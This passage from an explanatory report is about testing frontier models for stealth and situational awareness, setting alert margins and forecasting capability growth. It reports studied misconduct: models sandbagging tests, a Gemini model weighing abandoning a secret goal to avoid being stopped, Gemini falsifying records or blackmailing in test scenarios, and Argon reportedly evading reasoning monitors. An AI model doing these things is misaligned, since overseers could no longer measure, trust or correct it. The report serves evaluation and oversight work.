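Waiting for a good opportunity is a separate skill, and Anthropic found little of it. Prompting Claude Sonnet 3.7 to decide at each turn whether to attempt the side task didn't improve its results. In a different test, Opus 4 did extremely poorly when checks were intermittent, as they are in real deployment, but was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work differed in an obvious, foreseeable way. A developer should therefore include some challenges with easy opportunities among many poor ones, and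 score whether the model waits for the easy ones.

### When a model fails on purpose

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, makes sandbagging possible. A scheming model whose goal was to stay in use with little supervision would have a reason to look less capable than it is.

This creates a particular problem for situational-awareness tests, because passing requires a model to work out facts about its own circumstances, including that it is being tested. As models improve, their scores should rise at first, but could fall again once the models understand their situation well enough to recognise the test and have a reason to hide their ability. The developer then couldn't tell from a low score whether a model lacked the ability or was hiding it.

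A fixed margin works when the size of the gap between measured and actual ability is roughly known, but it can't cover sandbagging, because a sandbagging model chooses the size of the gap. For example, adding 0.81 in log-odds raises a 5% success rate to 11%, which is still below a 25% threshold, and a model that deliberately scores 5% could also score 0%.

The effect on the developer's conclusions can be large. In the earlier easy-test example, the developer began with a 20% chance that the model was at the target level, and a fail reduced it to 2%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a model at the target level would sandbag. A fail then reduces the developer's estimate only from 20% to 12%. The estimate would still be 11% even if every model at the target level were certain to pass when it tried its best.

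Google DeepMind's safety case acknowledges sandbagging as a limitation, but Barrett and colleagues criticise it for not arguing that sandbagging can be ruled out, offering a way to reduce it or analysing how much it would change the conclusion. They therefore treat the scores as lower bounds on ability. They also argue that the safety case assumes the lack of ability it sets out to prove, because even modest strategic awareness would give a model both the means and the incentive to underperform.

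The objection is strong because an inability argument is supposed to hold whatever the model's goals. If sandbagging is possible, a low score shows inability only if the model was trying, and whether it tried depends on its goals. No behavioural test could prove that the model did not sandbag, so requiring such proof sets too high a standard. It is still reasonable to ask how the conclusion would change if the model had sandbagged, and the calculation above is a simple way to answer that question.

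When Google checked Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts for faults, it also looked for sandbagging and found no examples. In a number of transcripts, the model clearly recognised that it was a language model in a synthetic environment. In one stealth challenge, it noticed an inconsistent time, put it down to the simulation and carried on. In another, it considered abandoning its secret goal to avoid being stopped, and used the word "sandbag", but decided to continue because it had been instructed that the goal was important.

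The situational-awareness suite tests partly for awareness, so signs of it are not alarming in themselves. The absence of visible sandbagging is moderately reassuring because Google's automated measures rated 99.98% of transcripts of the model's thoughts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about its output. But readable reasoning may leave out a consideration that affected the result. Google also found at least one sign of evaluation awareness in outputs from training, and warned that awareness of oversight at that stage may make sandbagging more likely.

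Anthropic also argues more broadly that Opus 4 didn't sandbag. Its training pushed hard for reliable performance, which would have made deliberate failure difficult to sustain. Its reliability also fitted a gradual trend across earlier models. For that trend to be misleading, models would have had to change quickly from being unreliable to being reliable and hiding it convincingly. Opus 4 would also have had to plan the deception without using its extended thinking. The argument therefore depends on models changing only gradually and needing to reason in writing. Anthropic says that its report doesn't straightforwardly cover two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly because both showed more evaluation awareness.

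### Evaluation awareness can push either way

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini did not always behave better when it was aware of a test, so a developer cannot assume it knows the direction of the error. The researchers ran Gemini in three sets of invented scenarios where it could act unethically, such as by falsifying records, cheating in a guessing game or blackmailing an executive. Another model then read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini had recognized that the scenario was invented and what it took the scenario to be.

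Gemini acted unethically less often when it thought it was in a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. Overall, its rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower in the runs where it clearly recognised that the scenario was artificial. The researchers conclude that such tests often don't give even a one-sided bound on how a model will behave in deployment. They found an association and don't claim to have shown that Gemini's beliefs caused its actions.

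Those scenarios test propensity rather than capability, but the finding probably still matters for stealth scores. A model that treats a stealth challenge as a puzzle is likely to try hard, which a capability test requires. If the model suspects a safety test, it may hold back out of caution, with no plan to mislead the developer, and its score will then be too low, just as if it had sandbagged.

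### Checking whether the model tried

No fixed margin covers deliberate failure, so a developer needs separate evidence that a low score reflects real effort. If a little fine-tuning on similar tasks sharply raises a model's score, the model probably had the ability already. A score far below what the model's general capabilities would predict is another warning sign, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends further testing in such cases.

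Testers can also change what the model believes is at stake. They could give it the same tasks twice, saying once that the results will help limit its future behaviour and once that they serve another purpose. A consistent difference in performance would suggest that the model adjusts its effort. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale, but hasn't yet developed a version sensitive enough to detect subtle sandbagging. It has also tried filtering out test material that looks artificial, though it expects that making the tests realistic enough will take more work.

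An outside evaluator can use both a model's reasoning and information from its developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

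If these checks raise serious doubts, the developer should record the result as unknown instead of counting it as a fail. An unknown result can't support a claim that the model is below the target level, however far its score is from the alert threshold.

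## Leaving a margin for progress between tests

Even a perfect test measures only a model that already exists. The developer will keep training new models and rely on the last result for them until it tests again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a critical capability level (CCL), the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL.

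The developer also needs time to act on an alert. Suppose it tests a model in January, and the model falls just short of the alert threshold. In May it tests a newer model, which sets off the alert, and the developer needs two months to install better monitoring, which starts working in July. The January threshold therefore has to be low enough that models stay below the target level for six months, although the tests are only four months apart.

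Google's definition of an alert threshold covers only the months until the next assessment. Google also says it may choose specific mitigations only once a model reaches a capability level, because it can't always predict which ones will be suitable. It would then need time to design the mitigations as well as install them. A developer could avoid this part of the margin by keeping a new model out of use until the mitigations are ready, but its own staff may already depend on the model.

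### When Google tests again

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability, but it didn't say how many months would pass between tests. Under version 3.1, Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached the capability level.

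Later versions of the same model go through a shorter process:

1. After a post-training run (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), Google compares the new checkpoint, or saved version, with the last one that had a full assessment. It looks at the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. If the model has materially improved, Google may run lighter versions of its safety evaluations to confirm that it is still below the capability levels.
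3. Google repeats the full assessment if it also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

The condition in step 3 is stricter than the one Google described for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to require another assessment. The extra condition saves work when a model has only become better at, say, translation, but Google must then judge whether an improvement matters for safety before running the full tests that would show this. The lighter evaluations could inform that judgement, though Google doesn't commit to running them every time.

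Google may also test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. Google DeepMind says it tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, but it doesn't say how long the intervals are. Google published stealth and situational-awareness results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, in February 2026. It published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its next frontier model, eight months after that, in October. Google may have tested more often internally, so outsiders can't tell from these dates how many months of progress the buffer has to cover.

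With a calendar interval, the developer knows how many months of progress the margin must cover. An interval that depends on releases can grow longer if a release is delayed, and the developer may keep improving its models in the meantime. Developers could instead retest after a fixed increase in training compute. That would track model development more closely, but it would miss gains from better training methods or agent software.

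In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues ask developers to justify how long a safety case stays valid and to specify what behaviour would invalidate it sooner. They point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful. Developers will therefore be working to build abilities that the safety case relies on the model lacking. A developer could meet the request with a written rule that the last result expires as soon as any checkpoint passes two more situational-awareness challenges or an agent gains access to a new production system. Staff could check these conditions every week without repeating the whole assessment.

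### Models at work before their release

A trigger tied to external release suits misuse better than scheming. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, but a model could sabotage its developer's code or research as soon as employees start using it. Google's framework also covers high-risk internal deployments, which need approval once a model has reached the relevant capability level. But to apply that rule in time, Google must already know that the model has reached that level. The framework allows tests at any stage of development but doesn't guarantee a full assessment before internal use begins.

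Argon shows how much work a model can do in this period. Google introduced it on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's engineers were already using the model to debug, design algorithms and move large codebases. In an early demonstration, a team of Argon agents analysed memory use across Google's data centres and applied changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes.

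*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, about two weeks after the first outsiders gained access. The publication date doesn't show when Google ran its tests, and Google may have finished them before any of this work began. The order matters with this model because Google says, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the tracked capability level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness. If employees used Argon widely before Google reached that conclusion, they were relying on a margin left after testing an older model.

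### Testing one version and releasing another

Google ran the stealth and situational-awareness tests for Gemini 3 Pro on what it called a "similar earlier version". It judged from its general capability evaluations that the final version was not materially more capable, and expected it to perform similarly. The outside safety testers also used an earlier version. Google did more in other areas, testing the final version on its hard cyber challenges and running some extra tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in case the final version needed a full reassessment.

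Whether this was good enough depends on how closely stealth and situational awareness follow general capability, and Google's results suggest that they follow it loosely. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many hard cyber challenges as the Gemini 2.5 models, but its stealth and situational-awareness scores were broadly similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro, improved sharply on situational awareness but barely changed on stealth.

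Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better on general benchmarks, so a general check would have caught that change. A late adjustment that leaves those benchmarks almost unchanged would be harder to catch. For example, training a model to inspect its tools and settings before starting a task could make little difference on a mathematics test but a large difference on challenges that it can solve only by examining its own set-up.

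Retesting the final version would have taken fairly little work, because software scores most of these challenges. Fifty attempts at each of the fifteen challenges come to 750 runs. A developer that can't do all of them could rerun the challenges the earlier version came closest to passing. If it doesn't retest at all, it should count the time from the date of the version it tested, since the model kept changing after that.

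### Adding up the margin

A developer can combine the allowances by converting success rates to log-odds, as with the elicitation gap. One simple formula is

alert = target − elicitation gap − *g* × (*t* + *m*) − noise allowance,

where *g* is the monthly growth in log-odds, *t* is the number of months between tests and *m* is the number of months needed to install mitigations. The formula is an illustration, not a method that any developer has published.

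Suppose a model reaches the target level when it succeeds on half of its attempts at a challenge, or log-odds of 0. Better elicitation would add 0.81, models improve by 0.25 a month, the tests are four months apart, and installation takes two months. The allowance for noise is 0.82.

| Step | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target level | 0 | 50% |
| Subtract 0.81 for the elicitation gap | −0.81 | 31% |
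| Subtract 1.50 for six months of growth | −2.31 | 9% |
| Subtract 0.82 for noise | −3.13 | 4% |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows why such a low score is worrying. A model that scores 4% in one test round, or 2 of 50 attempts, may have a true success rate of 9%. With better elicitation it would succeed 18% of the time, and after six months of progress its successor would succeed 50% of the time. The alert therefore goes off at 2 successes.

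To use this with a count of passes, the developer would lower the pass bar on every challenge from 50% to 4% and keep the required number of passes the same. If the developer instead accounts for noise by using the upper end of each challenge's confidence interval, the limit is 9%, and the rule clears a model only if it never succeeds in fifty attempts.

Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate of a rate this low. With two successes, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 13%. At the assumed rate of growth, successive models would take more than ten months to go from the bottom of that range to the top. The next table shows how often the alert would go off at different true rates, and how much time would remain before a successor reached the target level.

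| True success rate | Months left at steady growth | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 9% |
| 2% | 12 | 26% |
| 4% | 9 | 60% |
| 9% | 6 | 95% |

Because of the noise allowance, the alert catches almost every model that is six months from the target level, but it also goes off about a quarter of the time for models that are a year away. More attempts would separate the two groups better. With 200, the developer would need a smaller noise allowance and could set the alert at a higher success rate.

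The alert threshold is sensitive to the time between tests. If employees start using a new model four months after the last assessment, but the next assessment doesn't happen until an external release two months later, the interval is six months. The alert threshold then falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. With eight months between tests, it falls to 1.6%.

The margin is equally sensitive to the rate of growth, which is difficult to estimate from small samples. Suppose a model succeeds on 2 of 50 attempts and its successor, four months later, succeeds on 5 of 50. The log-odds have risen by 0.98, or about 0.25 a month. But the 95% range for the monthly change, by the usual approximation, runs from a decline of 0.2 to an increase of 0.7. A cautious developer would use a figure near the top of the range and accept more false alarms.

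### When progress comes in jumps

The formula assumes that models improve by about the same amount every month. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of environments that people can solve in full, show how far off a modest growth estimate can be. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard test software, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

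If we treat these scores as success rates, which is only a rough comparison, the log-odds rose by 5.8 in less than six months. That is about 1.0 a month, four times the rate in the worked example. A developer with its alert set at 4% would have had a model below the alert in March and one above the 50% target level in September.

Yet the increase looks fairly steady in log-odds, at roughly 1.0 a month both before and after July. The apparent sudden jump in percentages may be fast growth that started near zero, where even large improvements barely change the percentage. Three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish this. If it is right, log-odds are still a good scale for the margin, but the assumed speed is wrong. At 1.0 a month, the formula puts the alert at about 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts.

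The three situational-awareness challenges that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to solve consistently are more relevant than ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't measure stealth or situational awareness. Google DeepMind doesn't give earlier models' success rates with that result. But even if an earlier model had succeeded half the time and the new one 98% of the time, the log-odds would have risen by 3.9, or 1.3 a month over the three months between Google's publication of results for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the earlier model had succeeded 10% of the time, the rise would be 2.0 a month.

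Some of that gain may have come from Google DeepMind testing Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for each answer. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was among the earlier models that had not solved the three challenges consistently. The gain was also uneven, so a margin based on the average score across the suite would not have reflected how quickly results on those three improved.

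Success rates on long tasks should grow fast because gains at each stage compound. In the earlier five-stage example, raising the success rate at every stage from 40% to 60% lifted the rate for the whole challenge from 1% to 8%. The log-odds rose by 0.81 at each stage but by 2.1 for the whole challenge. A developer that estimates growth from short tasks could therefore leave less than half the margin that a long task needs. Recording how many stages the model completes would give earlier warning, because that number rises well before the overall success rate does.

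A period without progress doesn't justify a small margin either. A developer using the Gemini results up to February 2026 would have estimated about zero growth in stealth. Eight months later, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching a level that requires both stealth and situational awareness. Zvi also reports that Argon can often get around monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive, although this makes it worse at hard tasks.

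Google's cyber tests gave much more warning. A Gemini 2.5 model had set off the cyber alert by November 2025, at least eleven months before Google reported in October 2026 that it could not rule out a model approaching the CCL. For misalignment, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold in February 2026, and the next frontier model was possibly approaching the TCL. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because Google replaced the misalignment CCLs with the TCL in April and commits to alert thresholds only for CCLs. Even so, the published results included no intermediate warning for stealth and situational awareness.

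Growth could also speed up if models start doing more of the work of building their successors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it does find that AI is automating some components of the work. A developer should therefore revise its growth estimate when its own research speeds up, without waiting for the next safety scores to confirm faster growth.

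### Larger margins or more frequent tests

A developer that expects faster progress can lower its alert threshold or test more often. The next table applies the formula to different testing intervals and rates of growth, with the same allowances for elicitation and noise and the same two months for installation. Each figure is the success rate that would trigger the alert.

| Months between tests | Growth of 0.25 a month | Growth of 0.5 a month | Growth of 1.0 a month |
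|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |

Frequent tests make the alert easier to measure, and they can reduce false alarms even though each test is another chance for one. Suppose the developer's models stay at a true success rate of 1% all year. If the developer tests every four months and sets the alert at two successes in fifty, the chance of at least one alert during the year is 25%. With monthly tests, the smaller margin lets the developer set the alert at four successes in fifty, and the chance of any alert in twelve tests is only 2%. If growth really is 0.25 a month, the monthly tests also have a 98% chance of catching a model whose successors are three months from the target level.

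How often a developer can test depends on the kind of test. A study with hundreds of participants or a panel of outside experts is too slow to repeat every month, but automated challenges can be run on each new checkpoint. Most of the stealth and situational-awareness suites are automated, so these abilities are easier to test frequently than manipulation or biological weapons capabilities. To catch a sudden jump in ability, testing after every major training run is more useful than testing on a fixed monthly date, because the developer sees the new ability before staff start using the model.

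Testing many checkpoints creates a new problem if the developer can choose which result to rely on. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 9%, and two or more successes in fifty attempts trigger an alert. Each checkpoint has a 95% chance of triggering the alert, but there is about a 24% chance that at least one of the five will not. A developer that released that checkpoint because of its low score would be selecting it for a lucky result. The developer should instead apply the highest score among closely related checkpoints to all of them, at least until a rerun with more attempts shows a real difference.

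Neither approach works well if installation is slow. At a growth rate of 1.0 a month, the developer must set the alert at 1% even with monthly tests, because two of the three months in the margin are for installing mitigations. If the developer builds and tests its monitoring in advance and can switch it on immediately, the alert rises to 6.7%, or about three successes in fifty. In the formula, cutting a month from installation raises the alert as much as cutting a month from the interval between tests, and the developer has to build the monitoring only once.

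## Forecasting when models will cross a threshold

A safety margin makes an alert go off early enough, but a developer also needs to forecast when its models will reach the alert threshold or the target level. The forecast helps the developer decide how soon to test again and whether slow preparations, such as building a monitor, have to start now. The developer can make the forecast by extrapolating past scores, predicting new ones from a model's general capabilities, or asking people for their estimates.

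### Extrapolating past scores

Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a stealth challenge, and its successor succeeds on 20% six months later. The log-odds have risen from −2.94 to −1.39, or 0.26 a month. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, so at that rate models will reach 50% in about another 5.3 months (1.39 / 0.26). If the true slope is half as steep, they will take 10.7 months, and if it is 50% steeper, 3.6 months.

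The choice of scale affects the answer as much as an error in the slope does.

| Assumption about growth | Months until 50% |
|---|---|
| 2.5 percentage points a month | 12.0 |
| 0.26 in log-odds a month | 5.3 |
| Doubling every three months | 4.0 |

Log-odds are again the most sensible scale, because they don't compress progress near zero and can't produce a forecast above 100%. Extrapolating with a straight line still assumes that the trend is linear in log-odds.

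Chance adds more uncertainty. Suppose each of the two rates comes from 100 attempts. The standard error of a log-odds value is roughly √(1/successes + 1/failures), which gives *s*₁ = 0.46 for the older model and *s*₂ = 0.25 for the newer one. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are their log-odds, the projection for *t* months from now is

*L*₂ + (*t*/6)(*L*₂ − *L*₁),

with a standard error of √((1 + *t*/6)²*s*₂² + (*t*/6)²*s*₁²). Treating the error as normally distributed turns the projection into probabilities.

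| Months from now | Chance that the true success rate is above 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 8 | 79% |
| 12 | 93% |

A developer should plan around the early part of this table rather than the best guess of 5.3 months. With the 5% limit from the earlier cost example, an alert becomes worth raising after about 2.7 months, so the developer has to test again by then. If its mitigations take two months to install, it must start installing them within about three weeks.

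The table assumes that the trend continues, so the real uncertainty is larger. A third test halfway between the other two would show whether the trend bends, though it would not affect the slope of an ordinary least-squares line.

When the alert depends on how many challenges a model passes, each challenge needs its own forecast. Suppose the alert requires six passes, a pass requires a 25% success rate, and a model already passes three challenges. It succeeds on 15%, 10% and 5% of attempts at the next three. If the log-odds of success on each rise by 0.26 a month, those challenges will reach 25% after 2.4, 4.2 and 7.1 months, so the alert is about seven months away. Extrapolating from their average success rate of 10% would put the alert 4.2 months away.

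Training compute can replace time as the horizontal axis. If the newer model in the first example used four times as much compute as the older one, the log-odds rose by 0.78 per doubling. At that rate, reaching 50% would take another 1.8 doublings, or about 3.4 times the newer model's compute. A developer planning a run with five times that model's compute would therefore know before starting that the new model would probably cross the threshold, even without better training methods or agent software.

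### When the score is still zero

A success rate of zero has no finite log-odds, so we can't calculate a slope from two zeros in a row or from a zero followed by 4%. The starting point is also unclear. Fifty failures in fifty attempts are compatible with a true rate of 7%, which would reach 50% in ten months at the speed in the example, but also with a true rate of 0.1%, which would take more than two years.

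Testers can use partial credit to estimate the missing slope. In the earlier five-stage challenge, where the success rate at each stage rose from 40% to 60%, testers who ran fifty attempts each time might see no complete successes in the first round and four in the second. The stage results are much more informative. If the improvement took six months, the log-odds of success at each stage rose by 0.135 a month. To complete the whole challenge half the time, a model must pass each stage about 87% of the time, and at that rate of improvement models would reach this level in another 11 months. This forecast assumes that all the stages are equally hard and improve together. If getting past the monitor is the main obstacle, that stage needs its own forecast.

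Testers can also build easier variants of the challenge, for example with a monitor that checks less often. Suppose a model passes the easy variant half the time, and the real challenge is harder by 4 in log-odds. The model would then pass the real challenge about 1.8% of the time, so fifty attempts would all fail 40% of the time, and models would need about 15 months to reach 50%. This forecast depends on the gap of 4, which testers can't measure until a model sometimes succeeds at the real challenge. With a series of variants, each slightly harder than the one before, they can measure most of the gap and guess only the last step.

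A signal inside a model might give warning before any score changes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this on small transformers by tracking a known internal precursor of a capability during training. The capability appeared about 19% later in training than the precursor, so a precursor at step 10,000 would predict the capability at around step 11,900. The predicted intervals were correct in 39 of 40 cases, and the method raised no false alarms in 33 constructed negative cases.

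The paper does not claim that this works for frontier models. The method also requires a capability whose internal mechanism researchers already understand. Stealth draws on planning, persuasion and covering up traces, so it is unlikely to have a single precursor.

### How far back to look

A forecaster also has to choose which past results to include. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for this horizon, depending on where the data begin. The last column below extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

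| Data since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The long window has more data, but much of it comes from models built with methods that developers have since replaced. The short window reflects current methods but includes few models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's original suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 relied on only six data points. The post accepts the faster pace in the new figures but predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. A chart by Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. This figure shows no sign of a slowdown, but a fit over three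 years would be slow to show one.

The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A developer that revises its stealth suite could similarly change its forecast without changing its models, unless it reruns the older models on the new version.

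The published record on stealth and situational awareness is too short to give forecasters much choice of which period to fit a trend to. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro in many cases scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A flat or falling trend never reaches a threshold, so a forecaster extrapolating from those results could not have given a crossing date, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on situational awareness just three months later. When recent scores are flat or falling, forecasters should use a growth rate from related agentic tasks instead of assuming zero growth.

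### Predicting from general capability

A new model usually has scores on many general benchmarks before anyone tests its stealth, so a developer could try to predict one from the other. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this for other skills in two steps. They fitted a straight line to the general capability *z* of the best models against release date *x*, and then an S-shaped curve to the benchmark success rate *y* against *z*:

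*z* = *cx* + *d*

log-odds(*y*) = *kz* + *h*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives log-odds(*y*) = *kcx* + (*kd* + *h*), which is again a straight line over time. The two-step method therefore makes the same assumption about growth as the worked example, but it can use more data because the second step can include every model with both scores, even those far behind the frontier.

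The researchers tried two measures of general capability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The other was PC-1, a single score that captures most of the variation across a set of benchmarks. They then tested six methods on 38 models by fitting each method to the older models and predicting the scores of the newer ones.

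| General measure used | Typical error starting from release date | Typical error starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Elo | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| PC-1 | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Adding a general measure improved forecasts that started from the release date. But some test periods were as short as two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. An error of eight percentage points is also large for a developer whose alert threshold is a 4% success rate.

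The second equation is the difficult one for stealth, because Gemini's stealth scores have followed its general capability only loosely. A developer could improve the fit by running its older and smaller models through the automated challenges. If the points still scattered widely, the developer would know that general benchmarks couldn't replace the suite.

Measures of general capability can also show that an old growth rate is out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April 2026, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 a little over four months earlier. By the paper's calculation, that was 2.66 times the normal rate of progress, below the fivefold increase it uses as a threshold for automated AI research. If progress in stealth sped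 up by the same factor, the 5.3 months in the worked example would shrink to two.

### Does awareness grow with model size?

If situational awareness changed predictably with model size, a developer could forecast it before training a larger model. Chaudhary and colleagues claim to have found such a pattern for evaluation awareness in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). They studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

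The researchers used a probe, a method for detecting a distinction in a model's internal activity. For each model, they took pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two. They then measured how well that difference sorted 400 new items. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random test item and a random ordinary-use item in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score's distance from 0.5 grew with model size roughly as a power law, so multiplying the size by a fixed factor multiplied the distance by another fixed factor.

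However, the researchers left out the Qwen models, citing earlier reports of contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material during training. Their appendix shows that Qwen didn't follow the trend. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Neither of its two checks for contamination supported simple memorisation as the explanation.

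| Family | Parameters, in billions | Best probe score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

The score rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen, and falls throughout in Gemma. The power law also can't continue indefinitely, because the score's distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. Both studies report the best result from any layer of the model, so models with more layers have more chances to get a high score by chance.

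A strong internal signal doesn't mean that a model can use it, either. The smallest Llama model had the highest probe score, 0.87, but when Manek asked it directly whether items came from tests or deployment, only 51% of its usable answers were right. Google's challenges also require a model to act on what it has worked out. All the models in both studies are small by frontier standards. Size alone is therefore a poor basis for forecasting when a model will pass the situational-awareness suite.

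### Asking forecasters

People can take into account information that trend lines leave out, such as a new training method or a company's plans for its next model. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026 cover three of the same benchmarks, so we can roughly compare the accuracy of people and trend lines.

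| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Median survey forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecasts for the first two assume the best publicly known agent software, while the RE-Bench forecast assumes little elicitation. This difference may explain part of the RE-Bench forecast's error. The RE-Bench result also covers only five of the seven tasks.

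Both methods badly underestimated Cybench scores. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents hadn't extrapolated existing trends, and that many expected developers to avoid reporting high cyber scores. The first explanation can't be the main one, since the researchers who did extrapolate came only four points closer. They forecast that Cybench scores would reach 90% around December 2026. Linear interpolation in log-odds between their two figures gives 82% in about July 2026, so the forecast was roughly six months late. With an error that large, a developer that tests every four months could miss a crossing.

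The trend forecast predicted that models would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the level of the human experts, around December 2026. Models passed that score about a year earlier. The 95% interval included the correct date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That width reflects the real uncertainty, but it makes the interval almost useless for scheduling tests.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. This is the closest it came to stealth, because OpenAI's "model autonomy" category included avoiding shutdown by human operators. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that autonomy would rise from low to medium, a 60% chance of the same rise for cybersecurity, and a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,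 the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill, but they give no reason to rely on a median forecast of when a model will reach a risk level.

These respondents expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They still underestimated Cybench scores and the biological risk, so a developer shouldn't assume that enthusiasts' forecasts will err on the early side.

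Experts also disagree widely with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a large forecasting panel, found that this disagreement contributed about as much to the variation in forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty did. A developer that relies on one expert's range would therefore miss about half of the variation.

Some of the disagreement is about what a score means rather than when a model will achieve it. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that people still disagree significantly about what tests of AI research ability imply. A developer can separate the two questions by asking experts when a model will pass six challenges, and then how likely such a model is to get around real oversight. If the experts agree on the date but not on the danger, testing more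 often won't settle the disagreement.

Asking forecasters the same question again also shows how their opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes repeating a question its panel was asked in summer 2025, along with a new forecast of METR's time horizon. A developer could likewise repeat its forecasting questions after each test round.

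### Stating a forecast that can be scored

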